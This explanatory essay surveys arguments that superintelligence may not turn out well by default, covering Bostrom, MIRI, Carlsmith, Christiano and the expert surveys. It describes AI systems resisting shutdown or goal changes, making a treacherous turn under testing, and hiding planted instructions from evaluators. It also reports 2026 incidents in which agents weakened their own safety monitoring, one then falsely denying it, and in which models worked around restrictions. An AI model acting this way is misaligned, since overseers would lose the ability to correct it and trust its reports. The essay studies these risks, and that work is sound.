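# Why superintelligence might not turn out well by default: the traps that must be avoided

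## What it means to say that a good outcome is not the default

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans in practically every cognitive domain, from mathematics and engineering to persuasion and political strategy. Several leading AI companies openly aim to build machines of human-level ability, and once they have them, profit and competition will give them reasons to keep going. Some philosophers and AI safety researchers argue that a good future would take deliberate effort, because people who intend no harm could still bring about a much worse one by following ordinary incentives. They disagree with the many people who expect that such machines would cure diseases and make everyone rich, and that the future would then go well with little further effort.

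### The terms

Superintelligence is a matter of ability. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini suggest "supercapability" as a better label, because the arguments don't depend on an AI being conscious or having humanlike desires, only on its being very good at tasks that help in gaining power.

Alignment is the degree to which a system does what the people it serves want. The term applies to institutions as well as machines. A pension fund that enriches its managers, for example, is poorly aligned with its pensioners. Misalignment in AI often starts with a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure. Bales and colleagues describe developers who wanted a program to win a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points. The program learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of winning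 the race.

An intelligence explosion is very rapid progress that results when AI improves AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, roughly estimates how fast that progress could be. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and efficiency gains let the same hardware do about ten times as much, so AI research effort could grow about 25-fold a year. If AI one day does as much research as all human researchers, and each contribution counts as one unit, the total would rise from two units to about 26 in a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century's worth of technological progress within a decade is more likely than not. Their estimate assumes that the trends of early 2025 persist, and diminishing returns could stop AI from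 accelerating its own improvement.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all the others. The entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, adds that what gives an actor this advantage changes over time. A weapon that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. The entry also says that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it. A world with one dominant AI-equipped power is called unipolar, and a world with several is called multipolar.

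Lock-in is a state of affairs that becomes practically impossible to change for a very long time. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) favours a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of society locks in at some moment if its long-run form was notably uncertain before that moment and far fewer possibilities remain afterwards. Unlike the first definition, this one includes a regime that its ruler could reform but never will. Lock-in could happen even though societies have always changed. They changed partly because rulers died and could not fix the values of their successors. An AI that enforced a constitution would not have that weakness if its later versions were checked against stored copies of the original.

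The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case, but Ord also counts the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". So an existential catastrophe need not kill anybody. Philosophers still disagree about the exact definition. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether the loss should be measured in potential or in expected value. The choice matters if, for example, a bad ruler could reform but probably never will, because a good future is then still possible but should not be expected.

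### The claim

The default outcome is what happens if people and institutions follow their ordinary incentives and make no special effort to steer the result. These incentives already produce a good deal of prudence, because companies fear lawsuits and regulators enforce existing laws. The claim is that this much prudence would not be enough to count on a good future.

The claim that a good outcome is not the default is conditional. It describes what would probably happen without a serious effort to prevent a bad outcome, and people easily mistake it for "the outcome will probably be bad". Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a bad outcome is 80% without that effort and 10% with it, and that there is a 90% chance people make the effort. The overall chance of a bad outcome is then 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 17%. Someone who accepts these figures believes both that a good outcome is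 not the default and that a good outcome is likely. Calling the bad outcome unavoidable would mean that effort makes no difference, which people who write papers urging others to prepare are unlikely to believe.

A fishery shows the difference. Suppose ten boats fish a bay that holds up to 1,000 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave behind grows by a quarter before the next season, up to that limit. If each boat takes 20 tonnes, 800 remain, the stock recovers to 1,000, and the fishing can continue indefinitely. A skipper who takes one more tonne keeps all of it. To restore the stock, the fleet would have to catch 1.25 tonnes less next season, but ten boats share that cut, so the skipper's own part is only an eighth of a tonne. Every skipper has the same incentive. If each takes 30 tonnes, the stock at the start of each season falls from 1,000 to 875, then 719, 523 and 279, and in the fifth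 season the boats take the last fish.

None of the skippers wanted to ruin the fishery, and all of them might have voted for a limit of 20 tonnes. Ruin is still the default in the bay, but an enforced quota would prevent it, and in a town with a long habit of agreeing quotas, ruin is unlikely. The bay is a small example of a trap, a bad outcome that ordinary incentives lead people into and that is hard to escape. Researchers worry that with superintelligence, people may no longer be able to impose the necessary rules by the time the danger is clear.

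Researchers disagree about how bad the default is. Bales and colleagues describe a small group of pessimists, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who think human extinction is the default result of advanced AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10%, and David Thorstad doubts that the risk is even that high. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses "default" in a narrower sense, to mean that most possible final goals would give a rational agent some reason to seek power. Even if that is true, the default outcome for society could be good, provided developers reliably built systems with unusual goals. If it is false, society could still come to harm in some other way.

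### The optimistic presumption

Many people presume, without spelling it out, that new technology will turn out well, and there is good evidence for this. MacAskill and Moorhouse grant that over the last century technology brought far better medicine, farming and access to information, but add that it also brought nuclear weapons and industrial animal farming. This record supports the view that technology is good on average. But the average is the wrong statistic for a technology that might remove the chance to try again, because one very bad outcome can outweigh a long run of good ones.

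People also correct their mistakes. A carmaker recalls a faulty model, and the next one is safer. But correction needs time, someone who notices the fault and someone with the power to act. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. They acknowledge that AI advisers might help a leader in a future crisis, but human brains and institutional timetables would still set the pace of many decisions. People could also fail to notice the fault. Developers have relied on human evaluators to spot and penalise bad behaviour in AI models, which stops working once evaluators can no longer follow what the models do.

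The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued, roughly, that companies will see to safety themselves because a catastrophe is bad for business. Bales and colleagues find this reasonable in principle, but reply that good motives help only if developers can foresee a system's misbehaviour before they release it, and that competition shortens the time they spend looking.

One hope is that a wiser machine would also be kinder. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, a capable AI has "a decent chance" of discovering the same ones that people do. The paper also observes that an agent can break moral laws, unlike physical laws. A machine might therefore know what is right and do something else. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues instead that intelligence and values can't be separated, because what an organism learns depends on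 what it needs to survive and flourish. That may well be true of a fox, but a fox does not care about the welfare of hens, and values that come with intelligence need not include concern for anyone else.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would also be able to reflect on its goals, and so might not keep an arbitrary one. Bales and colleagues reply that many capable people in history threatened large parts of humanity without reflecting on their goals in this way. Even the economist Bryan Caplan (2016), in a point-by-point reply to Yudkowsky's case for alarm, agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". Greater intelligence alone is therefore poor evidence that a system will be kind. Kindness has to be established for each particular system, though none of this proves that a superintelligence would be unkind.

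### Three families of trap

Most of the traps in this literature fall into three overlapping families. Loss of human agency means that people can no longer steer events, either because an AI system seizes control or because people hand over one task after another until little is left to them. Power concentration means that a very small group gains control over a society or the long-term future, possibly with AI that obeys them perfectly. A coordination failure occurs when everyone acts sensibly alone but the joint result is one that nobody wants, as in the bay. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists power concentration and enfeeblement among its systemic risks and covers races and collective action problems separately. The separation is useful because a coordination failure often leads to one of the other two.

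Ord sorts dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them, and his categories are similar to these families. The EA Forum's entry on dystopia illustrates the kind that nobody wants with a thought experiment by the writer Scott Alexander, in which everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who breaks either rule. Everyone hates the system, but it endures because no one can safely be the first to stop. An enforced dystopia is one that some people want and impose on the rest, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In a desired dystopia, most of the inhabitants are content, or appear to be. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined people handing over so much to digital minds that a rich and busy civilisation carried on with nobody conscious in it.

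That last example raises the separate question of how good the future would be if humanity survived and stayed in charge. Forethought distinguishes surviving from flourishing and argues that a surviving civilisation might achieve only a fraction of the value it could. The question also affects how we judge an AI takeover. A machine civilisation would probably keep growing after displacing people, so anyone who calls the takeover bad for the very long term is judging that this civilisation would be worse than the human one. This is the same kind of judgement about quality that we make when we compare two human futures.

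### What disempowerment is

Disempowerment is the loss of people's ability to command resources or influence outcomes. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) sets out to remove an ambiguity in the term by distinguishing two kinds of power. "Power over" someone is the ability to get that person to do what they would not otherwise do, while "power to" is the capacity to do a wide range of things. Illegitimate power over others always has a victim, because whoever is under it has lost something. Gaining "power to" need not have a victim. A researcher who cures a cancer, for example, gains wealth and can do more with it, and the patients can do more as well.

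It is a mistake to infer that people will lose power because AI systems will gain it and one party's gain in power is another's loss. The two premises use "power" in different senses. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that resources and technology help with almost any goal, which concerns "power to" do things. One party's gain is another's loss only when the power is illegitimate "power over" others.

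Bales therefore asks what else would have to be true, and separates three kinds of loss:

- Domination is subjection to illegitimate power.
- Incapacitation is the loss of the capacity to build a decent daily life, with food, shelter and friends.
- Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the course of civilisation.

People might live very well and still be disenfranchised, for example if AI systems ran the rest of the galaxy and left people most of the Earth's resources.

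Bales argues that AI systems would probably dominate people by force only if their abilities fell in a middle range. Weak systems could not manage it, and very strong ones would have little use for human labour and little to fear from human resistance. Force would also have to serve them better than trade, which is far from obvious in a multipolar world where people could ally with some systems against others. A second route to disempowerment doesn't require abilities in that range. A system whose goals extend over vast times and distances might take the resources people need without trying to control anyone. Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is relatively strong if we grant such goals and extreme capabilities, but that the arguments for granting them are speculative and the matter is unsettled. The paper covers only AI systems that actively seize power, but its three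 kinds of loss apply equally well to people who use AI to rule others and to societies that grow too complex for anyone to steer.

### From one machine to many routes

Between 2008 and 2014 Yudkowsky, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and above all Bostrom gave the worry its classic form, in which a single system with the wrong goals becomes vastly more capable than people and takes control. Ord's book still treated an existential catastrophe as one decisive event, though by then the range of scenarios had begun to widen. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a world that slowly goes wrong by optimising what it can measure, and in 2021 another researcher, Andrew Critch, described competing automated companies that no one could stop. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a "decisive" hypothesis, in which catastrophe comes as an abrupt, large-scale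 event, from an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions weaken institutions, markets and trust until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. In 2025 separate groups of researchers wrote about societies that gradually stop needing people, and about coups by a few people with loyal AI. Researchers still consider the older scenario alongside these newer ones.

Recent taxonomies sort these routes by intent, speed and the number of actors. Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm and whether it comes from one agent or from many interacting. It lists sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. These distinctions affect which safeguards work. Checking customers' identities may stop a would-be poisoner, but it doesn't prevent a harm that no customer intends.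 Where many systems interact, there may be no faulty part to find. Chin borrows the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of a "normal accident", in which each component appears to work as intended but small failures combine in ways that nobody foresaw.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes four starting points: misaligned AI acting on its own, harmful use by people, failures inside organisations, and competitive deployment. None of them requires the AI to be hostile. The paper also breaks the slow route into steps, in which authority passes to AI systems, people's meaningful influence shrinks, and then the realistic means of regaining it disappear. A society that has delegated authority but can still replace its systems and revise its rules has not reached the last step. Each step needs separate evidence.

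## Bostrom's argument: a superintelligence with the wrong goals

The best-known argument for expecting a bad outcome by default comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a chapter on whether the default outcome is doom. Bostrom argued that the first superintelligence may gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that its goals would then determine what happens to everyone else. Those goals could be almost anything, because great intelligence doesn't make a machine care about people. Yet almost any goal would give the machine reasons to gather resources and remove threats. People might threaten it. They are also made of matter it could use, and they need more such matter to live. Unless the machine's makers had taken special care over its goals, humanity could quickly become extinct.

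Bostrom offered this as the outline of an argument for a *plausible* default, admitted that it had loose ends, and then discussed how a project might prevent the outcome. Some parts of the argument now look more convincing than others.

### A lead that nobody can close

A machine can decide everyone's future only if nobody else can stop it. Bostrom thought that one project might pull that far ahead because a system that improves itself could improve very fast. In Bostrom's model, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort that goes into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it:

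dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is the effort put into improving it ("optimization power") and R is the difficulty of improving it ("recalcitrance"). If R is constant and a fixed team of people does the work, O is constant too and I grows linearly. Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, O rises in proportion to I and growth becomes exponential. But if R also rises in proportion to I, because each improvement is harder than the last, growth is linear again.

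The faster capability grows, the more power a project gains from the same head start. If two projects follow the same path six months apart, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival when capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable when it doubles every month.

*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a largely admiring review of the book, collects doubts about this step. The economist Robin Hanson argued that "intelligence" is a name for having many good mental tools, so there is no one place to improve it and no obvious way for one project to outpace the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology speeds up its progress. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggested that complexity might stop machines from advancing far beyond human ability. Bengio later became much more worried,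 and in 2023 he gave a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic" (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). Hanson's objection is harder to dismiss, because machines could far surpass people without any one project far surpassing the others.

Later versions of the argument rely less on a single leading system. Bales and colleagues point out that software is easy to copy, so a large population of capable systems might cooperate to gain power that none of them could gain alone. People might also give such systems power voluntarily, for example by letting them control military drones.

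### Almost any goal

A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. In this sense, the thesis is fairly modest, because an excellent planner can plan how to cure malaria or how to count the grains of sand on a beach.

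Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. But the thesis could survive even the discovery of moral truths that move every fully rational being to act. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that will fall on a Tuesday. We may call him irrational, but he could still be very good at planning. Similarly, a machine might plan very well but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp what is right.

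The argument so far concerns only what is possible. To make a claim about what is likely, Bostrom added that a machine that values only the digits of pi would be technically easier to build than one that values human welfare. That seemed natural when people imagined programmers writing a goal into the code. Developers of today's leading systems instead train a network on enormous amounts of human writing and then reward it for good answers, and it isn't obvious that this method would produce a machine that values only pi more easily than one that values human welfare.

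### Reasons that most goals share

Steve Omohundro had already argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that very different machines would behave alike in some respects. He described tendencies that advanced systems would have "unless explicitly counteracted", including tendencies to protect themselves, improve themselves and gather resources. A later blog post, *The basic AI drives in one sentence* (2016), reduces each drive to a line about a chess program. For example, if the goal is to play good chess and more resources would help, the program should try to get more resources. If changing that goal would mean less good chess, it should resist the change.

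Bostrom's version is the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that certain instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help with something else, are useful for a very wide range of final goals. Bostrom lists five: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. The second is a particular problem for developers, who normally fix faulty software by changing it. A capable agent can expect to achieve less of its current goal if someone replaces that goal, so it has a reason to prevent the repair.

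None of the five is universal. An agent might change its own goals to become a trustworthy partner in a deal, or rely on good advisers instead of doing the thinking itself. An agent among rivals of similar strength may find that grabbing resources isn't worth the trouble. Bales and colleagues also report an objection by the legal scholar Peter Salib. An AI that improves itself might produce a successor whose goals it can't control, so it would face the same alignment problem as its makers and might decide not to improve itself.

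### The paperclip factory

Bostrom's most famous example is an AI that runs a factory and whose one final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. At first this suits the owner. The system wastes less wire, negotiates better prices and keeps the machines running. As it grows more capable, it finds larger opportunities, such as buying competitors and designing better factories. No number of paperclips is enough, so it never has a reason to stop. Sooner or later the owner will want to switch it off, and since a stopped factory makes fewer paperclips, the system has a reason to prevent that. If it is strong enough by then to succeed, it will, without hating anyone, turn the Earth and then as much of the universe as it can reach into paperclips and the means of making them.

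Giving the AI a smaller goal may not solve the problem. Bostrom considers an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Suppose it has made and counted them, and is 99.9999% sure that all 32 meet the specification. Another inspection with better instruments would make it 99.99999% sure. The gain is only nine in ten million, but the AI has no other goal that the inspection would set back. It therefore inspects again, and then builds better instruments.

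The example depends on that missing cost. If the AI also counted each round of inspection as a loss worth one in a hundred thousand, it would stop at once, because the loss would exceed the gain. Developers could try to build in such costs, or build a system that accepts any plan with, say, a 95% chance of success. Bostrom replies in the book that nothing guarantees that the first plan to pass such a test will be modest. This is a fair warning to designers, but the example provides no evidence that training tends to produce agents like the paperclip maker, which pursues one quantity without limit and gives no weight to anything else.

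### The treacherous turn

Bostrom argues that testing an AI before releasing it may not reveal bad goals. An AI with bad goals that understands its situation has the same reason to behave well during tests as an AI with good goals, because both want to be released. Such an AI could make what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, cooperating while it is weak and turning on people once it is strong enough to win.

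*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* describes this happening after decades in which AI seems to become safer. Driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians, but each generation of machines is smarter and causes fewer accidents than the last. People conclude from real data that smarter AI is safer. Those who warned of disaster have been wrong many times, and large industries depend on further progress. Researchers then test a far more capable system in a closed environment, find that it behaves well, and release it.

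Testing can raise developers' confidence in a system only so far. Suppose they initially give a 50% chance that the system is safe, a 40% chance that it has faults that tests will reveal, and a 10% chance that it has bad goals and can pass any test they devise. Thousands of good results could rule out the ordinary faults. That would leave the other two possibilities at 50 to 10, so the developers' confidence that the system is safe would rise to about 83%. More tests of the same kind would not raise it further. For that, they would need a different kind of evidence, such as evidence from inspecting what the system is computing.

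A treacherous turn can happen without deceit. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For years it can do this only by giving helpful answers and earning money, and it does both sincerely. Then it becomes able to implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. Its goal hasn't changed, but it now has an option it lacked during testing.

Critics complain that this makes the theory impossible to refute, because bad behaviour confirms it and a scheming system would behave well anyway. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a related charge against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's version, saying that it offers no testable theory. The complaint is justified if someone treats good behaviour as a sign of danger, but Bostrom's argument supports only the weaker conclusion that good behaviour under test is limited evidence of safety. There should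 also be a stage when a system is clever enough to think of hiding its goals but not to do it well, and people could catch it then.

### How MIRI restated the argument

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, brought the case up to date in 2025. MIRI's *The Problem* makes five claims:

- AI will not stop at human ability.
- A superintelligence will very probably pursue goals.
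- They will very probably be the wrong goals.
- Building a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.
- A sufficiently aggressive policy response could still avert the catastrophe.

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at more than 90% without such a response, and they favour a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence until developers can align it.

Not everyone accepts that a superintelligence would pursue goals. According to Bales and colleagues, the engineer Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that people could build very capable AI without goals of its own. MIRI, however, holds that carrying out a long and difficult task is nearly the same as pursuing a goal. The chess program Stockfish keeps searching for a way to win whatever its opponent does, even though it has no feelings about winning. A system that could complete a large engineering project would need the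 same persistence. If its goal were to push a ball up a hill, it would treat a person in the way as an obstacle, just as it would a wall.

MIRI's main addition to Bostrom's argument is an explanation of how an AI system would acquire the wrong goals. Engineers "grow" a modern AI system rather than design it in detail. They choose a network and a measure of success, and a learning algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers until it scores well. The measure may reward something other than what the developers want, which researchers call a failure of outer alignment. Even if the measure is good, the system may acquire some other goal that happened to score well in training, which is a failure of inner alignment. MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic problem because developers have no reliable way to put a chosen goal into a system or to check that it is there.

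Its main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people evolved a taste for sugar and fat, which served that end well enough until junk food was invented. Bales and colleagues describe a small experimental example, in which researchers trained an AI to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters. It learned to pick up shields, which protected it, and kept picking them up in places where there were no monsters. During training, collecting shields and staying safe had earned the same score, so nothing in the training favoured one goal over the other. The experiment shows that this kind of failure occurs, but not how often it would occur in a system trained on a large amount of human writing about what shields are for.

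MIRI also cites January 2024 work in which Anthropic researchers showed that a model with secret instructions could hide them during safety evaluations, and that it reasoned, rather clumsily, about when to lie. The result shows that a hidden aim can survive safety testing, but because the researchers planted the instructions themselves, it leaves open whether ordinary training would create one.

MIRI also argues that developers must succeed on the first attempt that matters, because a failure with a superintelligence would leave nobody to learn from it. In the LessWrong comments on *The Problem*, a defender of the essay compared this to raising a dragon in a city. Even if the dragon grows slowly, lessons learned while it is small have to work the first time it is big enough to burn down the city. A critic replied that engineers make such leaps all the time. A machine built in America usually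 works in Australia, so anyone predicting failure has to say which differences between the two situations would cause it. Another objection was that *The Problem* passes too quickly over a period, perhaps of several years, in which AI systems of roughly human ability could help with safety research. One participant thought that three years of this would make an AI takeover three times less likely. That figure is only a guess, but the objection points to a real difference between Bostrom's abrupt leap and a gradual rise that leaves time to fix problems.

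### Carlsmith's calculation

In *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the argument easier to dispute by dividing it into six premises and giving each a probability. He did not assume a sudden leap in ability or a single dominant actor. The premises concern systems that make plans, understand how power would help those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so we can multiply the probabilities.

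| Premise, for the period to 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
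| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and called it highly unstable. By May 2022 the estimate had risen to more than 10%.

Careful people can reach very different totals by disagreeing about a single figure. Someone who puts the chance that safe systems are much harder to build at 80%, instead of 40%, gets a total of 10.3%, double the original. Someone who puts it at 10% gets 1.3%. Someone who is now certain that companies will be able to build such systems, and will want to, can replace the first two figures with 100%. The total then rises to 9.9%, nearly twice the original, even if their view of how dangerous the systems are hasn't changed. To reach MIRI's 90%, the six premises would need to average more than 98% each, since six premises at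 90% each give only 53%.

Using a chain of premises is a weakness of the method as well as a strength. A long chain tends to produce a small number, and people easily forget that each figure assumes the earlier premises are true. If safe systems are much harder to build and some AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, 40% may be too low for what follows. It may also be too high, if such a large disaster persuades governments to act. The total also leaves out every other route to catastrophe. The calculation is most useful for finding where people disagree, and most of the serious disagreement is about how hard alignment is and how well people could contain a failure.

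### What AI researchers expect

The main survey of expert opinion, from 2023, had 2,778 respondents. Of these, 1,321 were asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large figures. Depending on the wording of the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, as *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports. In an earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), experts gave about a one-in-three chance to a "bad" or "extremely bad" result, a wider category that could include outcomes humanity would recover from.

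The 2023 figures are old for such a fast-moving field, but researchers still use them as the standard. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares them with answers to the same question from 241 language models. The models' estimate is hardly independent of human opinion, because language models learn from what people have written, including a great deal about this risk.

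Some people who work on AI safety give much higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave a figure of about 50% but no time period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These estimates rest on different conditions, so averaging them would be meaningless.

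The surveys show that concern about extinction is common among people who build AI, and that most of them put the probability far below MIRI's 90%. They don't measure belief in Bostrom's argument, because a respondent might give a 10% chance of extinction while thinking mainly of war or engineered disease.

### Does counting goals prove anything?

Defenders of the argument often say that only a tiny share of the goals a superintelligence might have are compatible with human survival. MIRI compares the possible goals to lottery tickets, most of which lose. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general pattern: if there are many more Xs than Ys, and no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X.

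Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) reject this kind of reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Their target was a later report by Carlsmith, which argued that AIs might become schemers partly because schemers can have so many different goals. Belrose and Pope reply that a large neural network could fit its training examples in a vast number of ways, nearly all of which would give nonsense on new examples. Counting would therefore lead us to expect trained networks to fail on anything new, yet they usually do well. Training heavily favours some solutions over others, so we can infer very little from the number of possibilities.

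One reply is that networks generalise well partly because engineers spent years finding methods that make them do so. Developers can measure whether a network recognises a new photograph, but they have no comparable test for whether it has the right goal. This reply has some force, but it no longer relies on counting possible goals. The number of bad goals is no evidence that training will produce one, so anyone who expects it to must rely on evidence about training, such as the shields, or on the analogy with evolution. Optimists need evidence too, because networks' success at recognising photographs doesn't establish that they will acquire good goals.

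### Having a reason to seek power is not the same as seizing it

The philosopher David Thorstad objects to a different step. Even if power would help with most goals, it does not follow that an AI would try to take it, let alone take it from everyone. Money helps with almost any human project, but very few people rob banks, because most have other ways to get money, fear being caught, care about things a robbery would damage, or already have enough. Under the instrumental convergence thesis, power would be useful to an AI, but the catastrophe also requires that seizing power be the AI's best available action, all things considered, and that the AI then do it on a scale that disempowers humanity.

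Bostrom's defenders can reply that the bank robber's reasons for restraint might not apply to a superintelligence. One with a decisive strategic advantage would have little to fear from the police, and one that cared only about paperclips would have no competing loyalties and would never have enough. This reply answers Thorstad only for a machine that has both the decisive advantage and the single unlimited goal. Instrumental convergence therefore contributes less to Bostrom's argument than its fame suggests. For a system with several limited goals and strong rivals, a general reason to want power might lead only to careful management of its resources.

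### Need there be a conflict at all?

Some critics doubt that a superintelligence would come into conflict with people. They often cite the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which shows that even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with someone who is worse. Suppose that in an hour a machine can produce 100 units of research or 100 of food, and a person can produce 1 unit of research or 10 of food. If the machine grows 10 units of food itself, it gives up 10 units of research. If it buys the food from the person for 5 units of research, it saves 5 units, and the person gets 5 units for an hour's work instead of 1.

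But the law only compares trading with not trading, and a machine could instead take what the person has. Suppose the person lives on land that could hold enough solar panels to run ten more machines. Trade brings the first machine 5 units an hour, while taking the land brings 1,000. MIRI points out that people did not keep trading with horses after the car arrived, and many surplus horses were made into glue.

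However, many horses are alive today because people are fond of them. A superintelligence that cared even slightly about people might likewise leave them the Earth, since it would give up very little if it had the rest of the solar system to use. People might also find allies among rival machines, as Bales noted. So conflict is not inevitable even if a superintelligence's goals are partly wrong. The worst case is a superintelligence whose goals leave people out entirely, and counting possible goals did not settle whether training would produce one.

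### Evidence from current systems

In 2014 there was almost no evidence to inform this debate, but by late 2026 developers were publishing accounts of real misbehaviour. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic described the impact as minimal, but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

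OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by the middle of that month, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (Fortune, October 2026). *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) described two more serious cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the cause might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

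These cases resemble MIRI's picture of a system that treats a restriction as one more obstacle, and they are evidence against the hope that capable systems will do what their developers mean. They are much weaker evidence for a drive towards lasting control, because a system may get round a barrier merely to finish its current task. They also differ from the pure form of the treacherous turn, because these systems misbehaved while people could still catch them. Developers can learn from this misbehaviour, provided that their corrections remove the tendency and don't merely teach the systems to hide it.

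In October 2026, the evaluation group METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and judged Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. On this view, the main protection against catastrophe is the models' limited capabilities, which AI companies are working to expand.

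## Christiano's scenario: optimising what can be measured

Bostrom's argument concerns a powerful machine that takes its makers by surprise. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano called this the stereotype of an AI catastrophe and thought a real one would probably look different. In his account, companies and governments adopt AI widely, the systems do what people reward them for, and for a while everyone gets richer. But people can reward only what they can measure, so society gradually loses control over its direction. Some of the systems it depends on may then turn out to have been seeking influence all along.

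### Getting what we measure

A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try a thousand messages, see which ones work and send more of those. Christiano contrasts this with helping Bob work out whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants. Trial and error is little use for this second task, because the results arrive years later and are hard to interpret. Somebody has to understand the question well enough to judge the advice beforehand.

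Many goals come in pairs like this. Police can prevent crime, or they can reduce the number of crimes that people report. A government can help its citizens live well, or it can raise the satisfaction they report in surveys. The measurable goal is already easier to pursue, and Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap because it tries a huge number of strategies and keeps those that score well.

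A proxy may work well at first. A company's profit is a fair sign that it serves its customers. But the company may become so good at manipulating customers and capturing its regulators that it can profit without serving anyone. Police forces learn to reduce complaints by hiding their failures and discouraging people from complaining. Legislators pass laws that only seem to solve problems. Investors grow rich and try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers have become expert at convincing them that they have succeeded.

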